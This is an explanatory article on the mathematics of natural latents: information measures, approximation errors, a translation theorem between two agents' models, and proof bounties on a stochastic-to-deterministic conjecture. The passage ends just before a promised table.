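# Natural Latent Conjectures and Their Proof Bounties

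## Latent variables and how approximation errors are measured

A latent variable is a quantity in a statistical model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what people do observe. For example, temperature helps explain the motions of gas molecules, and a die's bias helps explain a long record of rolls. A natural latent is, roughly, a latent variable that contains all the information two parts of a system share and no information specific to either part. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, and David Lorell developed the theory of natural latents to determine when two minds with different internal models must still share a concept. In 2025 they offered cash bounties for two open conjectures in the theory. Both conjectures concern the size of approximation errors, meaning how far, in bits, a variable may fall short of the ideal conditions.

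In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. The two models give the same probability to every outcome of some data, and Alice and Bob agree on how to split that data into two parts, X1 and X2, but the models' internal structures may have nothing in common. In the example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a long list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. This raises the question of whether Bob's network contains something equivalent to the die's bias, which is a latent variable in Alice's model. More generally, the question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. The underlying difficulty, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, is that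 two models can agree on every testable prediction and still differ in internal structure.

Wentworth's interest in a guarantee comes from the natural abstraction hypothesis. In his 2021 project introduction, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he splits it into three claims: that for most physical systems a short summary contains all the information relevant far away, that these summaries are the concepts humans use, and that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same ones. The first two claims are empirical. The third, convergence, is more mathematical, and natural latents belong to it. If the third claim holds, researchers could hope to find human concepts inside a neural network, and an AI system could learn what people value even though people value trees and friends rather than configurations of quantum fields. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions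 with John Wentworth*, he gave his favourite evidence, which is that babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, far too few to find the right classification of images by brute force. Such evidence suggests that concepts often converge, but a theorem is needed to establish when they must. Critics of the hypothesis include Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*.

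### Five measures of information

The theory measures every approximation error in bits, using five standard quantities. In the examples, X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time.

- Entropy, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), is the average number of bits it takes to report the value of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits.
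- Conditional entropy, H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once one knows X. For the noisy copy it is 0.47 bits.
- Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For the noisy copy it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.
- Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), is the same reduction for someone who already knows Z. Two separate fair coins have no mutual information, but for someone who knows whether they match, each coin reveals the other, and the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.
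- Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)), is the average number of bits wasted by someone who encodes data from P with a code designed for Q. If P is the 90% coin and Q a fair one, it is 0.53 bits.

The figure 0.53 appears twice because mutual information is itself a divergence, from the true joint distribution to the one in which X and Y have the same individual probabilities but are independent. The same error can therefore appear as a divergence in one post and as a mutual information in another.

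### Reading the arrow diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell write most of their conditions as diagrams of variables joined by arrows, which statisticians call Bayes nets. Their use of them is slightly unusual. A Bayes net normally serves to define a distribution, and often to say what causes what. In *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, the distribution comes first, and a diagram states a property that it may or may not have. The diagram X → Y → Z states that

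P(x,y,z) = P(x) P(y|x) P(z|y).

In words: once Y is known, X has nothing to add about Z.

When a distribution does not quite have the property, the error is the divergence from the true distribution to the right-hand side of that equation. Any distribution satisfies P(x,y,z) = P(x) P(y|x) P(z|x,y), and dividing this by the diagram's factorization leaves P(z|x,y)/P(z|y). The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, which equals H(Z|Y) − H(Z|X,Y), or I(X;Z|Y). So the error of X → Y → Z is the information that X still carries about Z once Y is known.

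The arrows in a chain can point outward from any of its variables without changing the error, because P(x) P(y|x) and P(y) P(x|y) both equal P(x,y). The diagrams X → Y → Z and X ← Y → Z therefore have the same error. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* illustrates this with an assembly line on which faults at each step cause faults at the next. One can simulate the line by sampling the state after step 3 first and working outward in both directions. This order makes no physical sense, but it gives the correct probabilities. An arrow also does not imply that a dependence exists, since variables that are all independent of one another satisfy every diagram over them. The notation is useful in proofs because one can combine diagrams step by step and add up their errors.

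*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post from July 2024, lets the same variable appear twice in a diagram, as in Y ← X → Y. This diagram means that someone who knows X learns nothing more about Y from seeing Y, which is possible only if X determines Y. Its error is I(Y;Y|X), which equals H(Y|X). "X approximately determines Y" therefore means that H(Y|X) is small, which is a stricter condition than being able to guess Y from X most of the time. For example, if a guess is right in 99% of cases but Y is a random 1,000-bit string in the other 1%, the conditional entropy is still about 10 bits.

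### Mediation, redundancy and the two kinds of natural latent

A latent Λ satisfies mediation when X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. The diagram is X1 ← Λ → X2, and the error is I(X1;X2|Λ). Λ satisfies redundancy when each observable alone provides as much information about Λ as both together.

Either condition is trivial to meet by itself. X1 is a perfect mediator between X1 and X2, since someone who knows X1 has nothing more to learn about it from X2. A constant is perfectly redundant, since its value is known without looking at either observable. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* explains that mediation forces a latent to include everything the observables share. Redundancy keeps out what they do not share. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives an example that meets both conditions. One artist draws random green and purple lines, and a second artist copies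 only the green ones and adds new purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent because anyone can read them off either picture and, given them, nothing else in one picture provides information about the other.

Redundancy comes in a weaker and a stronger version, and the difference between them is the subject of the first bounty. Λ is a stochastic natural latent with error ε if

- X1 ← Λ → X2 holds to within ε: D(P(X1,X2,Λ) ‖ P(Λ) P(X1|Λ) P(X2|Λ)) = I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε;
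- X1 → X2 → Λ holds to within ε: D(P(X1,X2,Λ) ‖ P(X1) P(X2|X1) P(Λ|X2)) = I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ ε;
- X2 → X1 → Λ holds to within ε: D(P(X1,X2,Λ) ‖ P(X2) P(X1|X2) P(Λ|X1)) = I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε.

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen work with the mutual-information forms. These show a symmetry that is hard to see in the diagrams, which is that any two of the three variables are nearly independent given the third.

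A deterministic natural latent meets the same mediation condition, but each observable must nearly fix its value:

- Λ ← X1 → Λ holds to within ε: H(Λ|X1) ≤ ε;
- Λ ← X2 → Λ holds to within ε: H(Λ|X2) ≤ ε.

(Some results bound the largest of the three errors and others bound their sum. The two can differ by at most a factor of three.)

The definition of conditional mutual information gives the exact relation between the two versions of redundancy:

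H(Λ|X2) = I(Λ;X1|X2) + H(Λ|X1,X2).

The last term is the randomness that remains in Λ once both observables are known. It is never negative, so every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one with an equal or smaller error. The converse fails whenever this term is large, and the stochastic conditions don't limit its size.

A latent can be random even given all the data. *Natural Latents: The Math*, the post that introduced the stochastic definition, takes the probabilities of the observables as fixed and identifies a latent with a rule P(Λ|X1,X2), which gives the probability of each latent value for each possible pair of observations. If the latent is the bias of a die, the rule gives the probabilities a statistician would assign to each possible bias after seeing the rolls. A natural latent exists if and only if at least one such rule meets the conditions.

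### The exact case: a table in blocks

When all the errors are zero, the joint probabilities of X1 and X2 form a pattern that is easy to see, as in the following example.

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All the probability is in two blocks, an upper-left one with total 0.6 and a lower-right one with total 0.4. Let Λ be the label of the block. Either observable determines the label, because the values 1 and 2 occur only in the upper block and 3 and 4 only in the lower one, so H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X2) = 0. Within each block, X1 and X2 are independent. In the upper block, for instance, X1 = 1 has probability 2/3 and X2 = 1 has probability 1/2. Their product, 1/3, equals the joint probability from the table, 0.20/0.6. The mediation error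 is therefore zero too, and the label is an exact deterministic natural latent. Its entropy, 0.97 bits, equals the mutual information between X1 and X2.

Suppose the new latent is the pair (Λ, N), where N is a fair coin flip unrelated to the table. X1 and X2 are still independent given the pair, and X1 still adds nothing about the pair once X2 is known, because neither observable carries any information about the coin. All three stochastic errors remain zero. But H(Λ,N|X1) is now 1 bit, and with a thousand coin flips it would be 1,000 bits. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) also noted, in a March draft, that a natural latent with an independent coin flip attached is still a natural latent. This case is easy to fix by dropping the coin and keeping the label.

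The same fix works for every exact stochastic natural latent, because such a latent can exist only over a table in blocks. For any cell with positive probability, redundancy requires that the row alone and the column alone give the same distribution for Λ. Rows and columns linked by such cells must therefore all give the same distribution, and these linked groups are the candidate blocks. If a latent value could occur in two groups, independence of row and column given that value would put positive probability on cells where one group's rows meet the other's columns, but those cells are empty. So the latent determines the group, anything else in it is noise, and the group's label alone is a natural latent.

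The argument depends on the zeros in the corners. If every cell had positive probability, every row and column would be linked, so Λ would have the same distribution in every cell and carry no information about the observables. X1 and X2 would then have to be independent. Suppose that X2 comes from the wrong block 1% of the time. Every cell is now positive, and no exact natural latent exists. X1's block label is still almost as good as before, because its mediation error is zero, X1 determines it, and its entropy given X2 is about 0.08 bits. A theory that allowed only exact latents would have to reject this label, along with nearly every concept people use to describe the physical world.

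### The biased die: why real cases are approximate

The standard realistic example is a die of unknown bias. Wentworth and Lorell take 1,000 rolls and treat the first 500 as X1 and the second 500 as X2. They use batches because a single roll gives very little information about the bias. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the mediation error is exactly zero. Redundancy holds only approximately, because the two batches give close but unequal estimates of the bias.

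The approximation error is easiest to calculate for a coin. Suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and the coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The batches then share about 3.9 bits of information. The redundancy error of the bias, I(Λ;X1|X2), is about half a bit, because a second batch of equal size halves the variance of the estimate, which reduces the remaining uncertainty by about half a bit. For a six-sided die, which has five free probabilities, the error is about 2.5 bits. These errors stay roughly constant as the batches get longer, but the shared information keeps growing, by about half a bit for the coin each time the batch size doubles, so the error becomes small by comparison. For two single flips, the redundancy error of the bias is 0.20 bits, which is more than the 0.08 bits the flips share. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives two flips as a case in which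 no good natural latent exists.

The observed frequency of heads over all 2,000 flips is a poor substitute for the unknown bias. Someone who knows the overall frequency and the first batch can subtract to get the exact number of heads in the second, so the redundancy error rises from half a bit to about 6 bits. The last digits of the observed frequency contain a lot of information about individual flips, unlike those of the true bias, which are noise for practical purposes. *Natural Latents: The Math* warns that the subtlest mistakes with natural latents tend to involve this distinction.

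That noise also keeps the bias from being a deterministic natural latent. Written to ten binary digits, the coin's bias still has about 5.6 bits of entropy for someone who has seen one batch of 1,000 flips, and every further digit adds roughly another bit. Rounding the bias reduces this uncertainty. The coarsest rounding keeps only which face came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines that exactly, and Wentworth and Lorell calculated that the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. But the mediation error is then about 2.9 bits, because even when both batches are mostly heads, 90% heads in one makes 90% in the other far more likely than 55%. Each dropped digit makes the latent easier to determine from a single batch but leaves more of the agreement between batches unexplained. In the block table, the noise could be discarded without weakening mediation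 because it was cleanly separable from the label. The bias can't be separated from its noise in this way, and the first bounty concerns whether some deterministic latent always does nearly as well.

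## What natural latents guarantee about translation between two models

The central theorem about natural latents concerns two latents over the same observables. One of them, Λ, is a mediator, meaning that it satisfies mediation. The other, Λ′, is a redund, meaning that it satisfies redundancy. In the version of the theorem that Wentworth and Lorell now use, redundancy is the deterministic condition, so X1 alone and X2 alone must each nearly fix the value of Λ′. The theorem, Mediator Determines Redund, states that Λ then nearly fixes the value of Λ′ as well:

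H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

If the three errors on the right are zero, Λ′ is exactly a function of Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Pressure and temperature together are a mediator, because the molecules in the two chunks are otherwise unrelated. Whether the temperature is above 50°C is a redund, because measuring either chunk settles it. The theorem is obvious here, since anyone who knows the temperature knows whether it exceeds 50°C. It is less obvious for other mediators, such as the complete state of every molecule in the first chunk, but that state also determines whether the temperature exceeds 50°C. Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as the only pipe carrying information between X1 and X2, so any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

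### Two proofs of the theorem

The diagram proof relies on one lemma, which Wentworth and Lorell call the Dangly Bit Lemma. Suppose that X nearly determines Y, with H(Y|X) ≤ ε, and that some diagram containing X holds to within ε′. Then adding a copy of Y to the diagram, attached by a single arrow from X, gives a new diagram that holds to within ε + ε′. The added error equals I(Y;Z|X), where Z is all the other variables in the diagram. This can't exceed H(Y|X), because Z can't provide more information about Y than the uncertainty that remains once X is known.

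*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* applies the lemma twice:

1. Start with the mediation diagram, X1 ← Λ → X2. Its error is I(X1;X2|Λ).
2. Attach a copy of Λ′ to X1, which gives Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2. This adds at most H(Λ′|X1).
3. Attach a second copy of Λ′ to X2, which gives Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ′. This adds at most H(Λ′|X2).
4. Drop X1 and X2, which leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′. Dropping variables in this way never increases the error.

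The error of the last diagram is H(Λ′|Λ), so the theorem follows.

A second proof uses only the standard rules for entropies. It starts by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X1 would resolve and the part that would remain:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1,Λ).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), since extra knowledge never increases entropy on average. For the other term, adding X2 to one side of a mutual information can only increase it, so

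I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(X2,Λ′;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|X2,Λ).

The first term on the right is the mediation error, and the second is at most H(Λ′|X2). Adding everything up gives the theorem again, with the same bound. The entropy proof is shorter, but the diagram method extends more easily to models with many variables and a complicated causal structure.

The coin from the previous section shows how tight the bound is. Let Λ be the coin's bias and Λ′ the face that came up more often in the first 1,000 flips. The only nonzero error is the 0.058 bits of uncertainty that the second batch leaves about Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell first count the larger redundancy error twice, which gives a bound of 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, which they leave as an exercise to show. The true value of H(Λ′|Λ) is about 0.041 bits, lower than 0.058 because the exact bias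 tells us more about the first batch than a second batch of flips does.

The theorem also holds for more than two observables, and the proof then needs only two of them. If Λ makes all the observables independent, it makes any two of them independent, so one can choose the pair with the smallest errors. In a discussion under Wentworth and Lorell's announcement of the paper, the question came up of whether a single observable would be enough. It would not, because step 3 needs a second branch to attach the second copy to. With only X1, every latent, even a constant, is trivially a mediator, but a constant does not determine X1.

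### Minimality, maximality and uniqueness

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it in two ways. Suppose Λ is a deterministic natural latent with each error at most ε.

The first result, minimality, is that a natural latent Λ is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator nearly determines it. If M is another mediator, with mediation error δ, then H(Λ|M) ≤ δ + 2ε because Λ is a redund. In the example of the two artists, where the second copies only the green lines of the first's picture, the entire first picture is a mediator, and so is that picture together with the artist's diary. Both determine the green lines.

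The second is maximality, meaning that a natural latent Λ is the largest redund. Let R be any other redund, with redundancy errors of at most δ. Because Λ is a mediator, it nearly determines R, with H(R|Λ) ≤ ε + 2δ. For instance, one can learn the number of green lines from either picture, and that number is a function of the green lines themselves.

If two latents are both natural with errors of at most ε, knowing either one leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other. They are therefore the same variable up to relabelling and a small error, a relationship called approximate isomorphism. Not every pair of observables has a natural latent, but when one exists, it is essentially unique.

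*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, a March 2026 post, derives the exact form of this uniqueness result from a more general theorem by Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat's theory, condensation, splits a model's latent into pieces and assigns one to each subset of the observables. If two such models both achieve the best possible score for how economically they do this, each piece in one model is a function of the other model's pieces for the same subset and larger subsets containing it. A natural latent is a single piece assigned to the set of all observables. No larger subset exists, so the two models' pieces must be functions of each other.

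### The answer for Alice and Bob

Alice's question was when her latent, ΛA, must be a function of Bob's latent, ΛB. Besides agreement on the observables, Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2, which makes it a mediator. If Alice's latent is natural, minimality gives

H(ΛA|ΛB) ≤ I(X1;X2|ΛB) + H(ΛA|X1) + H(ΛA|X2).

Alice can calculate the last two terms from her own model, so all she needs to know about Bob's latent is how well it explains the connection between the two observables. In the die example, if Bob's neural network contains variables that make the two batches of rolls independent, any property of the die that Alice can reliably determine from either batch is a function of those variables.

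The theorem guarantees translation only from Bob's latent to Alice's. Bob's latent may include a great deal that Alice's does not, such as the position of every molecule, and she may not be able to reconstruct that information. For translation in both directions, Bob's latent has to be natural too. The theorem also guarantees only that a function from ΛB to ΛA exists, and does not provide a way to find it inside a large network or compute it efficiently.

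A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's announcement pointed out a possible use with AI systems. Suppose a human and an AI agree in their predictions about some future observations, the AI's latent is a mediator, and the human cares about a quantity that is a redund. The AI could then gather information about those observations, and the human could in principle work out that quantity from the AI's latent without seeing the observations. The reader added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining, and the argument does not apply in those cases.

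Wentworth and Lorell suggest a similar use in science. Someone working with an old theory can't know what concepts its successor will use. But if the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and the new one explains everything that connects them, natural latents in the old theory are functions of the latents in the new one. The paper's example of a concept that carried over is Newtonian gravity, which general relativity reproduces in the appropriate limit.

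The theorem does not establish that learning systems will use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect it. A system that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel benefits from sending the smallest mediator. A system that must keep working when some of its inputs fail benefits from tracking whatever the inputs share, and the largest such variable is the natural latent. Both reasons are plausible, but they depend on how the system was built and trained, which the mathematics does not specify.

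### Why no other latent gives the guarantee

Minimality makes a natural latent sufficient for translation. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that a natural latent is necessary. If Alice's latent is a mediator and a function of every latent Bob could use, then it must be natural.

The proof relies on X1 and X2 each being a perfect mediator between X1 and X2. Bob could therefore use X1 as his latent, in which case Alice's guarantee requires H(ΛA|X1) to be small. He could equally use X2, so H(ΛA|X2) must also be small. These are the two conditions for deterministic redundancy. Since Alice's latent is a mediator by assumption, it is a natural latent. If Alice can guarantee translation to within ε bits, her redundancy errors are at most ε.

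One assumption is that Alice's latent is a mediator, which does not follow from the guarantee. As a commenter on the paper noted, a constant is a function of everything Bob might use, but it is useless as a summary. Another assumption is that the guarantee covers every possible Bob. If Alice and Bob both happened to use X1, translation between them would be trivial, although X1 is usually not a natural latent. The paper's text includes this condition, but its graphical statement of the theorem omits it, according to the same discussion.

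The third assumption is that the two models make exactly the same predictions about X1 and X2. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but small differences between the models' predictions can sometimes cause large failures.

The importance of the necessity result depends on how plausible the Bobs in the proof are. A Bob whose latent is a copy of half the data has hardly formed a concept. If Alice had good reason to think Bob's model was more economical than that, other latents might also translate, and the theorem would not identify them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim only that natural latents are the most general solution "absent further constraints". Because the theorem assumes so little about Bob, Alice needs no theory of how he thinks, which matters if Bob is a kind of AI system that nobody has built yet.

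The argument is older than the paper. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a post from October 2024, calls it one of the earliest reasons for studying natural latents. In that version, two agents see the same spreadsheet, with one sample in each row and one feature in each column, and the latent must account for all the connections between the columns. Any set of columns that leaves out just one is a mediator, so Alice's latent must be a function of every such set. The converse did not quite work, because the natural latent conditions in use at the time guaranteed only that Bob could reproduce Alice's latent with some random noise added. The post weakened its definition of translation to match.

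### From the Telephone Theorem to natural latents

Wentworth had been looking for such results for several years. *A Correspondence Theorem*, from October 2020, examined when parts of a current model must have counterparts in any future theory that predicts equally well. It identified one type of correspondence that holds exactly when the model makes deterministic predictions about how some observables are related.

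*The Telephone Theorem*, from 2021, reached deterministic relations by another route. It takes its name from the children's game in which a message passes down a line of whisperers. Let M0 be the original message and M1, M2 and so on the later versions, each of which depends only on the one before. The proof has two parts:

- The mutual information between M0 and the current version can never increase along the line, and it can never fall below zero. It must therefore level off, and from then on each step preserves almost all of the information that is left.
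- If a step from M to M′ preserves the information perfectly, M and M′ must give the same probabilities for M0 whenever they can occur together. Let f(M) and f′(M′) be those probabilities. Then f(M) = f′(M′) with certainty, and all the surviving information about M0 is in that shared value.

A physical example is a sealed box of gas, where the messages are the states of all its molecules at successive times. Collisions soon scramble almost everything except the quantities that the dynamics conserve, such as the energy and the number of molecules. Physicists use these quantities to describe a gas. The second part of the proof resembles the block-table argument in the previous section, where the row and the column had to give the same distribution for the latent.

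The relation only has to become exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a small independent error of standard deviation σ in every cut. No string determines the length of another exactly, but the difference between the average lengths of successive generations shrinks toward zero. Even after infinitely many generations, the average gives the original length as accurately as one measurement with an error of standard deviation σ.

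One reader commented on the post that the mathematics was "pretty tautological". The reader summarized the theorem as saying that it is enough to keep the conditional probabilities of M0, and that information loss cannot continue forever. The reader also objected that the theorem fixes a single M0, whereas a useful abstraction should help predict many different distant things. The proof treated information as exactly conserved after some point, and the post gave no precise statement for information that only approaches a limit.

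Even so, Wentworth described the theorem as his main foundation for the mathematics of natural abstraction over the previous year and a half (johnswentworth, 2023, *The Lightcone Theorem*). In December 2023, he and Lorell introduced natural latents, which replaced the infinite chain with two observables and gave error bounds for the approximate case.

### The stochastic version and what determinism removes

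The first versions of the main theorem used the weaker, stochastic form of redundancy, in which X1 and X2 give the same information about Λ′ but neither has to determine its value. Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 paper uses this form in its theorem, Mediator Bottlenecks Redund, which states that I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ) is small. This means that once Λ is known, Λ′ provides almost no further information about the observables.

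This theorem needs an additional assumption. For example, let X1, X2 and Λ be independent fair coins, and let Λ′ record whether X1 and Λ match. Λ is a perfect mediator because X1 and X2 are independent. Without knowledge of Λ, a match has probability 1/2 whatever X1 and X2 are, so both stochastic redundancy errors are zero. But Λ and Λ′ together determine X1, so the quantity that should have been small is a full bit.

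The March paper excludes such cases with its independent latents condition, which requires Λ and Λ′ to be independent given the observables. The coin example violates this condition by one bit.

For Alice and Bob, the condition raises a further question, which the paper discusses under the heading "Under Which Model?". Each agent's model gives the probabilities of that agent's latent given the observables, but neither model specifies how the two latents are related. Suppose each latent consists of the block label from the previous section and a coin flip. If Alice and Bob mean the same coin, the two latents are identical, but if they mean different coins, each latent leaves one bit of the other undetermined. No observation of X1 and X2 could distinguish these cases.

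Wentworth and Lorell settled the matter by assuming that the latents are related only through the observables. Alice can make this true by replacing her latent with a fresh random draw from its distribution given X1 and X2. The new latent is a different variable, but it has the same joint distribution with the observables as the old one, so it is just as natural. In the die example, this replaces the true bias with a random guess drawn from the range that fits the rolls.

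The resulting guarantee is also weaker. Alice's latent is only a stochastic function of Bob's, so Bob can add his own noise to generate a value with the right probabilities, but he can't tell which value Alice's latent has. In the example of the coin with two batches of 1,000 flips, Alice's latent could be the exact bias and Bob's the first batch. The bias carries about 4.9 bits of information about all 2,000 flips, and Bob's latent lacks only half a bit of that, so the translation is good by the stochastic standard. But Bob would still need about 5.6 more bits to determine the bias to ten binary digits.

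One equation shows what the deterministic condition changes. Writing X for the two observables together,

H(ΛA|ΛB) = I(ΛA;X|ΛB) + H(ΛA|ΛB,X).

The first term is the information Alice's latent carries about the observables that Bob's does not, and the stochastic theorem bounds it. The second is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains once the observables and Bob's latent are known, which the theorem does not bound. If Alice's latent is deterministic, H(ΛA|X) is small, and the second term is at most H(ΛA|X). H(ΛA|X) also limits how much the two latents can depend on each other given the observables, because I(ΛA;ΛB|X) ≤ H(ΛA|X). So the independent latents condition holds to within a small error, and the choice of joint model hardly matters. Alice also doesn't need to replace her latent with a random draw.

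The September 2025 version therefore drops all of this. Its main theorem requires only the mediation and redundancy conditions, and it shows that Alice's latent is approximately an ordinary function of Bob's. Neither proof above assumes anything about how the two latents are related. In the coin-matching example, deterministic redundancy rules out Λ′ from the start, because X1 leaves a full bit of uncertainty about it.

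However, fewer latents qualify, and the exact bias of a coin does not. The coarsest rounding of that bias records only which face was more common in the first batch of flips. Any latent of Bob's that fully explains the flips determines this rounding with an error of at most 0.058 bits. But the maximality bound depends on Alice's mediation error, which is about 2.9 bits for this latent, so that bound is very weak.

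Wentworth and Lorell had already published the simpler deterministic theory, in July 2024, when they wrote the March paper. They used the stochastic version because they worried that results for deterministic latents alone would not cover enough real cases. They later called that paper "mediocre" and blamed the caveats that the stochastic version had required. They rewrote it once they believed they had proved that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever a stochastic one does, with a comparable error. That proof turned out to be wrong. The mistake does not affect the translation theorem, but it removes their reason for thinking that the deterministic version lost no generality.

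## The first bounty: can random latents be replaced by deterministic ones?

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists with comparable error. A proof would remove the worry that deterministic latents cover too few cases.

Written out, the stochastic-to-deterministic conjecture claims that there is a constant C with the following property. Whenever X1 and X2 have a stochastic natural latent Λ with error ε, they also have a latent Γ, possibly quite different from Λ, with

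I(X1;X2|Γ) ≤ Cε, H(Γ|X1) ≤ Cε, H(Γ|X2) ≤ Cε.

C must be the same for all distributions, since otherwise the claim would be nearly trivial. As Harwood and Gillen point out, three deterministic latents are available for any distribution. A constant has only a mediation error, I(X1;X2). A copy of X1 or X2 has only a redundancy error, H(X1|X2) or H(X2|X1) respectively. One of these three latents will always satisfy the claim if the permitted multiple of ε is large enough.

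### The terms

The announcement did not fix C. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that 2ε or 3ε would be fine and that a much larger bound might come down to their judgement. They wanted the bound to shrink to zero with ε. A bound of ε plus one bit, for example, would allow a full bit of error even when the original latent was almost perfect. They allowed one exception, an argument that spreads a fixed error over many systems until the error per system approaches zero, but they didn't expect the problem to need one.

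The bound also had to hold for large ε, so a proof could not rely on approximations that are valid only near zero. This matters for the theory's standard example, the bias of a six-sided die, which has a redundancy error of about 2.5 bits however many rolls there are. Wentworth and Lorell asked for roughly the same rigour as in their own posts. A counterexample could earn part of the money, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out any similar conjecture.

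They closed the bounty that August with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which later turned out to be invalid. Lorell (2026) gave the first valid proof in August 2026, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*.

### Proof of the exact case

When ε = 0 the conjecture is true, as we saw from the argument about tables in blocks. We can also prove it without a table, in two steps. The first step uses only redundancy, which requires x1, x2 and the pair (x1,x2) to give the same distribution for Λ whenever x1 and x2 can occur together. We label each value of X1 by the distribution it gives, and do the same for X2. The two labels always agree, so we call their common value G. Either observable determines G, and once G is known, the observables give no further information about Λ.

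Information theorists know this result as double Markovity. Hayashi and Zhao (2026), in *Double Markovity for quantum systems*, prove it by the same labelling before extending it to quantum states. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence* (2026) states that the two redundancy conditions hold exactly when such a shared label exists. The result was already an exercise in Csiszár and Körner's information theory textbook, as the June 2026 post *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* noted in connection with natural latents.

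The second step brings in mediation:

I(X1;X2|G) ≤ I(X1;X2,Λ|G) = I(X1;Λ|G) + I(X1;X2|Λ,G) ≤ I(X1;Λ|G) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

The last inequality holds because G is a function of X1, so knowing G can only reduce what is left to learn from X1 about X2. Both terms on the right are zero, the first by the labelling and the second by assumption. So G also satisfies mediation, which makes it an exact deterministic natural latent. In a table with blocks, G is the block label.

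### Where small probabilities break the proof

Most of the second step still works in the approximate case. For any G that X1 determines, the mediation error of G exceeds that of Λ by at most I(X1;Λ|G). The labelling is harder to extend. When redundancy is only approximate, P(Λ|x1) and P(Λ|x2) are usually close but not equal, and the first and last distributions in a chain can be far apart even if each is close to the next.

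For the coin of unknown bias with two batches of 1,000 flips, counts of 500 and 501 heads give almost the same distribution for the bias. Each additional head changes the distribution only slightly, but a count of 900 gives a completely different one from a count of 500. If every count gets its own label, G is the number of heads in the first batch, and the second batch leaves about 6 bits of uncertainty about it. If neighbouring counts always share a label, there is only one label, and the mediation error is 3.9 bits. The bias itself has a stochastic error of about half a bit. A proof has to use a labelling between these extremes, but the two batches will sometimes fall on opposite sides of any boundary between labels.

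Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* contains a more extreme case, which they built to show how two agents with similar predictions can have very different natural latents. X1 is a string of a million random bits. X2 is almost always a copy of X1, but with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ it is an unrelated random string. A copy of X1 is a natural latent with an error of about a billionth of a bit. But every pair of strings has some positive probability, so a search for exact blocks links all the strings into one block and returns a constant, whose mediation error is about a million bits.

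The exact proof therefore has no direct use on realistic distributions. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, from July 2026, calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", meaning that a distribution chosen at random will almost never have one. Wentworth and Lorell noted in 2023 that near-zero probabilities matter as much in the approximate case as zeros do in the exact one. It is difficult to decide which small probabilities to ignore.

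### Rounding the label of a coin

In the discussion under the announcement, one reader tried the conjecture on an example with 32 coins. Each coin has a 5-bit label, from 00000 to 11111, and the probability of heads rises in equal steps from 0 for the first label to 1 for the last. The latent is the label of a coin picked at random, X1 is the result of flipping that coin 200 times, and X2 is the result of flipping it another 200 times.

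Two hundred flips are not enough to identify the coin. For a roughly fair coin, the frequency of heads has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and neighbouring coins differ by only 3.2 points. A million flips per batch would clearly separate the labels and make this almost the exact case.

The reader suggested keeping only the first bit of the label, which records whether the coin favours heads. Most of the uncertainty is in the later bits, so the first bit is nearly determined by either batch. Wentworth and Lorell agreed with that but replied that the first bit is a poor mediator, like the coarsest rounding of the bias in the 1,000-flip example. Approximate calculations for each cut-off show the trade-off, in bits:

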